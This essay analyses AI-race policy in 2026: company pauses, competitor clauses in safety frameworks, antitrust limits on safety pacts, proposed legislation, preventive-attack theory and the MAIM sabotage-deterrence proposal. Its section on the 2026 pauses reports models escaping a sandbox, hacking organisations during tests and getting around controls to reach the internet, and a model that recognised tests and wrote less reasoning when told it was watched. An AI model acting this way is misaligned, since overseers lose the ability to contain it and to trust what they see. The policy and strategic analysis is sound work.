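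Washington has already shown it can act quickly. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Those orders applied to finished products. Limiting research would be harder because officials would have to know what happens inside the companies.

If an American company pauses alone, most of the business it loses probably goes to other American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds that even if all American developers slowed down, their lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese developers. So the competitors that matter most to a company's decision are those subject to American law.

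Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer, in what he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could well work for publishing risk reports, which takes little effort. A pause is harder to spread this way because a company that pauses loses time, which is what the companies are competing over. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

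### Safety policies that refer to competitors

Both companies have written this pressure into their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. A 2025 update lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez paraphrases this as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well."

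Her paraphrase leaves out the conditions. Before relaxing its own safeguards, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

The provision makes some sense for misuse, because refusing to help criminals prevents less harm if they can already get the same help from an unprotected model. It makes much less sense for loss of control, since one company's runaway system doesn't make another company's system safer. Although OpenAI has to remain more careful than the rival, the least careful developer still sets the baseline for everyone else.

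Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

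### The pauses of 2026

Neither policy prevents a company from pausing voluntarily, and both companies did so.

| Company and date of announcement | What it stopped | What had happened | Length and aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 18 | Some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run | A model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it | Two weeks for the first; the largest run stayed on hold until August 28 |
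| Anthropic, August 31 | External cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had got around security controls to reach the internet | To resume once OpenAI was confident in further safeguards |
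| Anthropic, November 30 | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks for pretraining, from November to January; releases to resume once Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused in August and was moving resources to safety. The escape was part of the Hugging Face affair, which also exposed a failure of supervision. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi describes how OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and noticed only after the attack.

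According to Rodriguez, OpenAI paused its biggest run because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote down much less of that reasoning. The pause had given OpenAI time to ask whether Astra was safe, but the testers told the company they could not tell. OpenAI alone decided what to do without an answer, and it released Astra in September.

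The September pause followed that release within weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this pause had also hurt its competitive position.

Anthropic's November delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

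Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, before it sold shares to the public. In it, the company told investors that it had recently put off training a new model for "more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic moved something.

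It is hard to tell how much the pauses hurt the companies. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He also wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. But both companies want credit for making a sacrifice, and both cite the harm when they ask for rules that bind their rivals. Anthropic's shares rose about 10 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but a major stock index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy.

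### What rivals released in the meantime

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to pause that month. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, the last after Anthropic had postponed its own training run.

The dates don't support the idea that rivals rushed to take advantage of OpenAI's pause. A frontier model takes months to train and test, so Anthropic must have built Opus 5.5 before OpenAI stopped anything in September, and Google had probably done most of the work on Gemini 4 by then. Companies released new models so often in 2026 that any pause of a few weeks was likely to overlap with several launches.

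Evidence that a pause caused a release would have to show that a company changed its plans, for instance by launching earlier after hearing that a competitor had stopped. The releases do show that a company pausing alone cannot count on others to wait, even when their leaders favor a slowdown. Opus 5.5, for example, appeared ten days after Amodei's September essay.

### Pledges that depend on everyone else

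A company could promise to stop if its rivals do, so that it wouldn't lose ground alone. Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches argued that the pledge would never have to be kept, because at least one rival would never slow down.

A pledge to pause that takes effect only if every company joins is hard to trigger. If five companies decide independently and each is 90 percent likely to join, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. A pledge that required only the two or three leading companies to join would be easier to trigger, but those companies would have to accept that the others might catch up.

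OpenAI made a broader offer on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and those limits could rise as safeguards improve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that they asked other developers to commit to the same.

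Their first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. They suggest comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. A shared measure would help companies see who had reached a threshold. But perplexity scores are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text, and a model that predicts text well is not necessarily dangerous.

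In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei welcomed it but argued that a single company backing out of its commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

Pledges are more credible if someone can check them. Amodei's September plan would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including to the training process. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. This shows that one company's example can influence another when the step requires little sacrifice.

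In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A month later METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. An evaluator in that position could also confirm that a delayed training run had not started, which would answer Tech Trenches' complaint.

But evaluators have received less access than promised. thezvi writes that the companies let evaluators in but don't treat them like employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

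Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf's deeper objection is that banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf expects AI evaluators to earn far less than the engineers they work beside and eventually to apply for jobs at the same company. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

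Evaluators can tell rivals and the public whether a company has paused, as long as the company lets them publish their findings, but they can't make it pause.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, whose title Amodei later borrowed. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026), and that the time could also be used to improve security and strengthen oversight.

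Wanting the option to pause is a much weaker position than wanting a pause, which may be why people at competing companies could agree on it. The letter was not binding, but it matters because companies fear losing researchers, among other things, if they pause. If many researchers would rather work somewhere that is prepared to slow down, a company that pauses has less to lose. The signatures don't show whether researchers would actually leave a faster company for a more cautious one.

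### Permission to coordinate

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by the leading companies to delay their products looks a lot like a cartel. Good intentions are a weak defense, as a society of engineers learned in 1978 when the Supreme Court ruled against its ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

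In September Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said that they would need government support. By November the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were advising companies on the problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Sharing information about security failures or a method for testing models carries fairly little antitrust risk. Agreeing on release dates or on how much compute each company may use for research is much riskier, but these are the agreements that would slow frontier AI development.

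The companies could ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. A favorable answer would not stop customers or competitors from suing, so firmer protection would have to come from Congress. Even with that protection, a company that expected to gain by racing could refuse to join.

### A law that binds every company

A law does not depend on every company's consent. In his November essay Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation:

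1. Companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A new frontier model must wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve its successors, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. If a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safeguards, the authorities can block its training or use.

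Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period that exempts safety research. He concedes that this is much shorter than 60 days, but argues that it stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. The difference between the two periods is a fair measure of how far a company that favors caution will go while its rivals can do as they like.

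Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, sees a difference between the two companies' proposals. Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman care more about how much smarter than people it becomes. Altman and Brockman's thresholds and Amodei's fifth principle are both safety checkpoints, which Rodriguez likes because they delay a company only for as long as the problem lasts. But these checkpoints rely on tests that models can increasingly recognize, and they take effect when a dangerous model may already exist. A speed limit takes effect earlier, but if it limits compute, better methods will gradually weaken it.

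Laws also need someone to enforce their spirit. thezvi suspects that a determined company could game any risk report, however carefully someone specifies it. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a different one for its own use.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. But federal legislation had largely stalled at the beginning of December 2026, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, calls the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic chilly.

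The prospects for a bill improve in January, when the Democrats take over both houses. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted in favor, a bill would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans, which he considers very hard at the present level of concern.

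He expects more from measures that both parties already support, such as making companies protect their model weights before they train more powerful systems, and from provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass. Public opinion also helps, and he cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development. But the popular measures are mostly about security and reporting, and none would make all the companies slow down together.

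### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are leading. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that regulating companies that can afford many lawyers lets them write the rules and "close the club behind them". He adds that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest.

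Part of the reply is that the rules would not apply to small companies. The framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws of their own and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every federal rule. An established company might be expected to oppose both. The blogger Alberto points out that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose any.

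Some suspicion remains, because a waiting period that applied to every frontier company would tend to preserve their current order. A company trying to overtake the leader would have to wait just as long as the leader to use its best new model. Whether that is a reason to reject the rule depends on how dangerous one thinks the race is. Karpf would rather see the government use the powers it already has, and cites the former antitrust official Lina Khan, who says the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

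The risk of self-serving rules is greatest when the leading companies write them together, with the government's permission. They could use a safety agreement to divide up the market or delay new competitors. If Congress allows such agreements, it could require the companies to publish the terms, admit any developer that meets the same standards, and reapply for permission after a fixed period.

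## Why a lagging state might attack a suspected leader

A company that fears a rival's AI project can try to outdo it or lobby for rules that slow it down. A state can also try to destroy it. Stopping the project removes the reason for an attack only if the other state believes the project has stopped and will not restart soon.

### Preventive attack, preemption and espionage

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND uses the term to cover missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations and coercive threats. The targets could be data centers, chip factories, power supplies, researchers or the models themselves.

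Preemption means attacking an enemy who is about to attack, as when a state bombs an airfield where crews are loading planes for a raid. If the state instead bombs an aircraft factory because it fears the planes that will exist in five years, the attack is preventive. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal and a preventive one usually is not, so governments have a reason to call their attacks preemptive. Israeli officials did so when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, but doc.surf's *preventive war*, an unsigned reference page, classes that war as preventive because it answered a more distant threat.

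A lagging state can use espionage to copy a rival's work while leaving the project running. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might prefer this to an attack. They could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results, and count on China to put the technology to better use. An attack would then be counterproductive. In Gan's scenario, where most of a follower's progress comes from the leader, an attack would destroy the follower's best source of ideas. A halt weakens this reason for leaving the leader alone, because once the follower has copied all of a halted project's work, the project is of no more use to it and may still be a threat.

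### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things both sides value, so that some settlement should always leave both better off. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows the other's strength and aims.

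Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year for two years. The winner of a war would take all of it for the rest of that time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning this year but only 30 percent next year.

- Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the declining state.
- Fighting next year would be worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so the rising state will not need to offer it more than 20 then.
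- Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, the declining state can expect only 100 + 20 = 120 from peace.

The declining state therefore fights. Both states would have preferred a deal in which the rising state gave up everything this year and 35 next year. The declining state would get 135, and the rising state 65 instead of the 50 it can expect from war. But next year the rising state would have no reason to give up 35 if 20 is enough to avoid war. The declining state would keep the peace if the shift in power were smaller. If its chance of winning fell only to 50 percent, it could expect 40 next year and 140 in total.

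Patell and Guest (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that the promise must hold after the balance of power changes. A penalty for breaking it that looks severe today might matter little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

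Intentions also change. Presidents leave office, and a leader with modest aims may acquire larger ones once domination becomes possible. A promise to halt has the same weakness, because the government that makes it cannot bind the next one.

A rival may not accept that a private company's project is separate from the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. An American company's halt might therefore do little to reassure Beijing if the US government had not endorsed it.

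### A test of whether attacking pays

Fear of a rival's future power is not enough to make an attack worthwhile. As a simple test, an attack pays when

b × s × L > c.

Here b is the probability the attacker assigns to the rival's project continuing, and s is the probability that sabotage works. L is the loss that a successful attack would avert, and c is the expected loss from attacking, including from retaliation.

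Suppose s is 0.5, L is 40 and c is 15. If the attacker is certain that the project continues, the left side is 20 and attacking is the better choice. Attacking is still better at b = 0.8, where the left side is 16, but not at b = 0.5, where it is 10. With these numbers, a halt protects the leader only if it brings the rival's belief that the project continues below 75 percent.

However, a rival's doubt that the halt is real cannot by itself make the halt provoke an attack. When a leader works openly, the rival already knows the project is continuing, so b is 1 before the halt and can only fall. For the halt to provoke an attack that would not otherwise have happened, it must raise L or s, or lower c. It could raise L by alarming the rival. Suppose the rival first puts L at 20, so that an attack on the working project is worth 10, which is less than c. The leader then stops and explains that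 its system is close to overwhelming power. If the rival raises L to 40 but lowers b only to 0.8, an attack becomes worth 16.

A halt can also reduce L, because a follower that expects to catch up within a year has less to lose by waiting than one that is falling further behind. The chance to catch up, which may tempt a follower to start a crash program, is therefore also a reason not to attack.

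The terms of the test resemble the four variables in a RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them as the kind of shift in power that a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. A state that expects to fight or submit later has more to gain by attacking now.

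### A project that stops just short

A leader might halt when its system is only weeks from giving it a decisive advantage. The danger may be most obvious then, but a promise to stop is also hardest to trust. The rival has to consider whether the project is still running and whether it will restart.

Suppose the rival is 90 percent sure that the leader has stopped, but thinks a stopped leader has an 80 percent chance of resuming before the rival catches up. The b in the test is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.82, and with the earlier numbers an attack is worthwhile. If the chance of resuming is 20 percent, b is 0.28 and an attack is far from worthwhile. Confirming that the leader's computers are idle therefore doesn't remove the rival's reason to attack if the leader could switch them back on and finish quickly.

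The rival can also wait. If it is certain that the leader has stopped and expects it to resume with a probability of 80 percent, attacking now brings a net gain of 0.8 × 20 − 15 = 1. Attacking after the leader resumes would bring 20 − 15 = 5. If the rival would always notice the restart in time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, because it avoids the losses from attacking a leader that never restarts. Waiting is still better as long as the rival has more than a one in four chance of noticing in time.

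This assumes that a later attack would work as well as an immediate one. A rival would have much more time to notice if the leader halted with months of work left than if it halted a few weeks before success, when there might be no time at all.

### What past attacks achieved

The best-known attempts to stop a rival's technology by force targeted nuclear programs. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain wrecked the heavy-water equipment at the Vemork plant in German-occupied Norway. German physicists needed heavy water for a reactor that might eventually have produced plutonium. The plant was working again within months, and American bombers attacked it in November. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

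Germany never got a reactor working, but its leaders had decided against a full-scale bomb program eight months before the first successful raid. The attacks therefore delayed research that was very unlikely to produce a bomb during the war. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so the raids did not risk starting one, and c in the test was low.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program before China had a bomb, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would join or at least tolerate action against the program, but Khrushchev was not interested. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or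 military risks. That September Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb on October 16.

An attack might have missed its target anyway. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant that they did not think was ready. The feared Chinese domination of Asia did not follow, and Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test. The decision not to attack looks wise in hindsight, but it does not prove that living with a rival's new power is always safe.

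Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had begun operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons had been unfocused until then. The attack gave Saddam Hussein a stronger reason to look for other routes to a bomb, and he committed far more people and money to a secret program to enrich uranium. Foreign intelligence missed much of it, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Supporters of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later and that a working reactor might have given it another way to build one.

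Iraq's later history is closer to the case of a leader whose halt nobody believes. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles, but it did much of the destruction secretly and kept poor records. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. The United States invaded in 2003, and the American team that searched the country afterwards found that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. The Bush administration had other motives for the war, but the case shows that a state that has stopped can still be attacked if it cannot prove it.

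Sabotage without open war has had smaller effects. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially confirmed this. Outside analysts estimated that it disabled about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months. Iran later installed many more. The attack did not start a war, which is much of the appeal of sabotage, but it delayed Iran's enrichment program only briefly.

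In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and the United States bombed three of the sites. In an early assessment, American intelligence analysts estimated that the strikes had set the program back by months. The Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, so they evidently did not think the first strikes had been enough.

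Iran is the nearest precedent for a project that stops just short of its final step. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. But Iran had continued to enrich uranium, which shortened the time it would need to build a weapon if he changed his mind. Holding off on building one did not protect Iran from attack while it continued these preparations.

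These attacks mostly delayed the target by months or a few years, and some made it more secretive or more determined. A year's delay to a nuclear program rarely decides anything by itself. A short delay could matter much more in AI, because a follower six to nine months behind could catch up if an attack stopped the leader for that long.

### What carries over to AI

A state that wanted a nuclear bomb in 1943 or 1981 needed material and equipment that were hard to make and move, but the owner of a trained AI model can copy its weights and store them in many places. Destroying a data center would destroy chips, but the model would survive if there were a copy elsewhere. The owner needs chips to run the model widely or train the next one, and replacing them could take a long time. An attack could therefore delay a leader that was still training its system. It would do less to a leader that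 had halted with a dangerous system already finished, since even a few surviving computers might run some copies of it.

Data centers are also numerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong argument against trying to eliminate a rival's whole AI industry, but a weaker one against trying to delay a single project, which might depend on a few large sites. Mueller warns that defenses may be of little value if they leave weak points unprotected, because an attacker can choose where to strike.

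Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed and hardened data centers with spare capacity, so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. These measures lower s in the test. But once a leader has halted, dispersal makes the halt harder to confirm because a rival must check more sites, so b may stay high.

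Nuclear programs also have thresholds that AI lacks. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and a test explosion is unmistakable. Mazarr sees no comparable moment in AI at which a rival would know it had to attack, and he doubts that intelligence about the other side's progress could be reliable enough to justify war. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

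Without a clear threshold, a government may keep putting off a decision to attack, or it may attack too early because it cannot tell how much time is left. A halt could provide that threshold if the leader says it stopped because the next system would be too dangerous to build.

The most important difference from the attacks on Germany, Iraq and Iran is that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Suppose a nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000 to the attacker on the scale used in the test. A 1 percent chance of causing one adds 10 to c, raising it from 15 to 25. An attack is then not worthwhile even if the attacker is certain that the project continues. But an attacker that expects to lose its independence or its existence would put L higher than 40. If it thinks L is also close to 1,000, the nuclear risk no longer rules out an attack.

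Nuclear threats are also less credible against small attacks. Mueller thinks there must be some level below which sabotage would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though neither side can be sure where it is. An attacker that expects to remain anonymous is hard to deter with any threat. Retaliating against the attacker's own AI industry may not deter it either, because a state that is losing the race might welcome equal damage to both sides. But attacks small enough to hide may achieve little, as Stuxnet did.

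### How likely analysts think an attack is

Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios and concluded that the absolute probability of preventive war over AGI is low, a finding they repeated in a retitled version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military power and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first. It is lower if the technology spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a lagging state then has time to catch up.

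Fearon, who helped explain why declining states attack, doubts that AI will put nuclear powers in that position. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI could conquer a nuclear power only by destroying all of its nuclear weapons in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, without a rehearsal. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs hidden in cargo. North Korea's nuclear weapons still protect it from invasion, even though it is far poorer and weaker than the United States.

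If Fearon is right, L is much smaller than advocates of racing or attacking suppose. His argument would fail if AI could control people's minds on a large scale, but he thinks it fanciful that AI could sway huge majorities at will. He also thinks discussion becomes pointless if we assume AI could do anything imaginable. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AI work everywhere at once, including one's own, because nobody could trust a government with such a system.

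Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that people asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives no reason to think such a victory is likely. More practically, they worry that even false fears of a first strike could make leaders quick to shoot in a crisis. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they also think a race would make a confrontation over the island more likely to become a war. Such a war could start even if no one planned to attack a data center.

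At the other extreme, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), expect rivals to answer an aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they reason that great powers would fear for their survival and would use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes, to stop the project. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

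Some of this disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is for war, while Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction includes covert sabotage, which has smaller downsides for the attacker. An open Chinese missile attack on American data centers seems very unlikely, because every preventive attack in the past cases was on a state without nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage of one project is easier to imagine, and it could lead to war if the victim identified the attacker and retaliated.

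Leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more than whether those beliefs are right. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND's exercises on how the United States should respond to the arrival of AGI, participants who thought AGI would favor the first mover wanted a more aggressive response. This shows how beliefs affect advice in an exercise, but it doesn't show that a government would order an attack.

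Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not think a moment of decisive disadvantage is approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. He wrote in early 2026, before Mythos alarmed Beijing, so Chinese leaders may have become more fearful since.

Patell and Guest note that a rival may not be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that the United States would use it to destroy its adversaries. If a rival gives each of these an even chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability that all three are true is one in eight. The outcome it fears would then have to count as a loss of 320 for L to be 40. A halted leader can therefore avoid an attack without removing every doubt about its intentions, and may only have to make the worst outcome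 somewhat less likely.

Burdette and Demelash also find that states are relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology was worth, and might be better able to attack and defend itself. Similarly, a leader that halted while its rival kept working would become the declining power in Fearon's sense. It might then attack the rival's project, which it would know was still running, instead of restarting its own.

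## Whether the threat of sabotage can restrain a race

A government that expects rivals to sabotage its AI project may decide that a bid for dominance is not worth starting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang had placed the "AI War" advertisement two months earlier. If the threat of sabotage does deter governments, a leader has less to gain by racing, and a leader that halts could threaten sabotage to stop a follower from exploiting the halt.

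### What the proposal threatens

The threat mainly targets what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that runs entirely without people, rather than all AI development. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A rival would have reason to stop it because a state that kept control of the process might gain a decisive advantage, and one that lost control would endanger everybody.

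The possible responses escalate, beginning with states spying on the project to learn what to target. They could then secretly interfere with its training or equipment, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on its data centers and power supply. Physical attacks come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they are probably unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a deterrent, not calling for attacks on other countries.

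Much of the proposal is about preventing this standoff from becoming a war. States would tell each other how they would respond to different actions, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for something worse. They would build large data centers far from cities and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They would also agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last forever, and they hope that once tensions ease, several countries could supervise a slow recursion together and share its benefits.

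"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary halt because armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. It also argues that states would break a treaty backed by neither verification nor the threat of force. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to supply that threat.

### Whether states already face this threat

The proposal combines a prediction that states will sabotage bids for dominance with a recommendation that they make this threat into a stable system. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the two are hard to tell apart, and a defender commenting on their article conceded that the proposal could have been clearer. The difference matters because someone can expect the sabotage and still think it is a terrible way to keep the peace.

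The prediction's timing is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture", but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they expect it to become the default once nations realize it is possible.

Oscar Delaney later estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. By his definitions, the six-month delay needs only the first two steps, so its chance is 42 percent.

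Events in 2026 have so far offered little support for the prediction. Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Beijing, which reportedly responded by pushing Chinese companies to match it. However, Mythos was not a case of recursive self-improvement, and successful covert sabotage might never become public.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

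| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that may soon lead to superintelligence |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Stops or delays the project |
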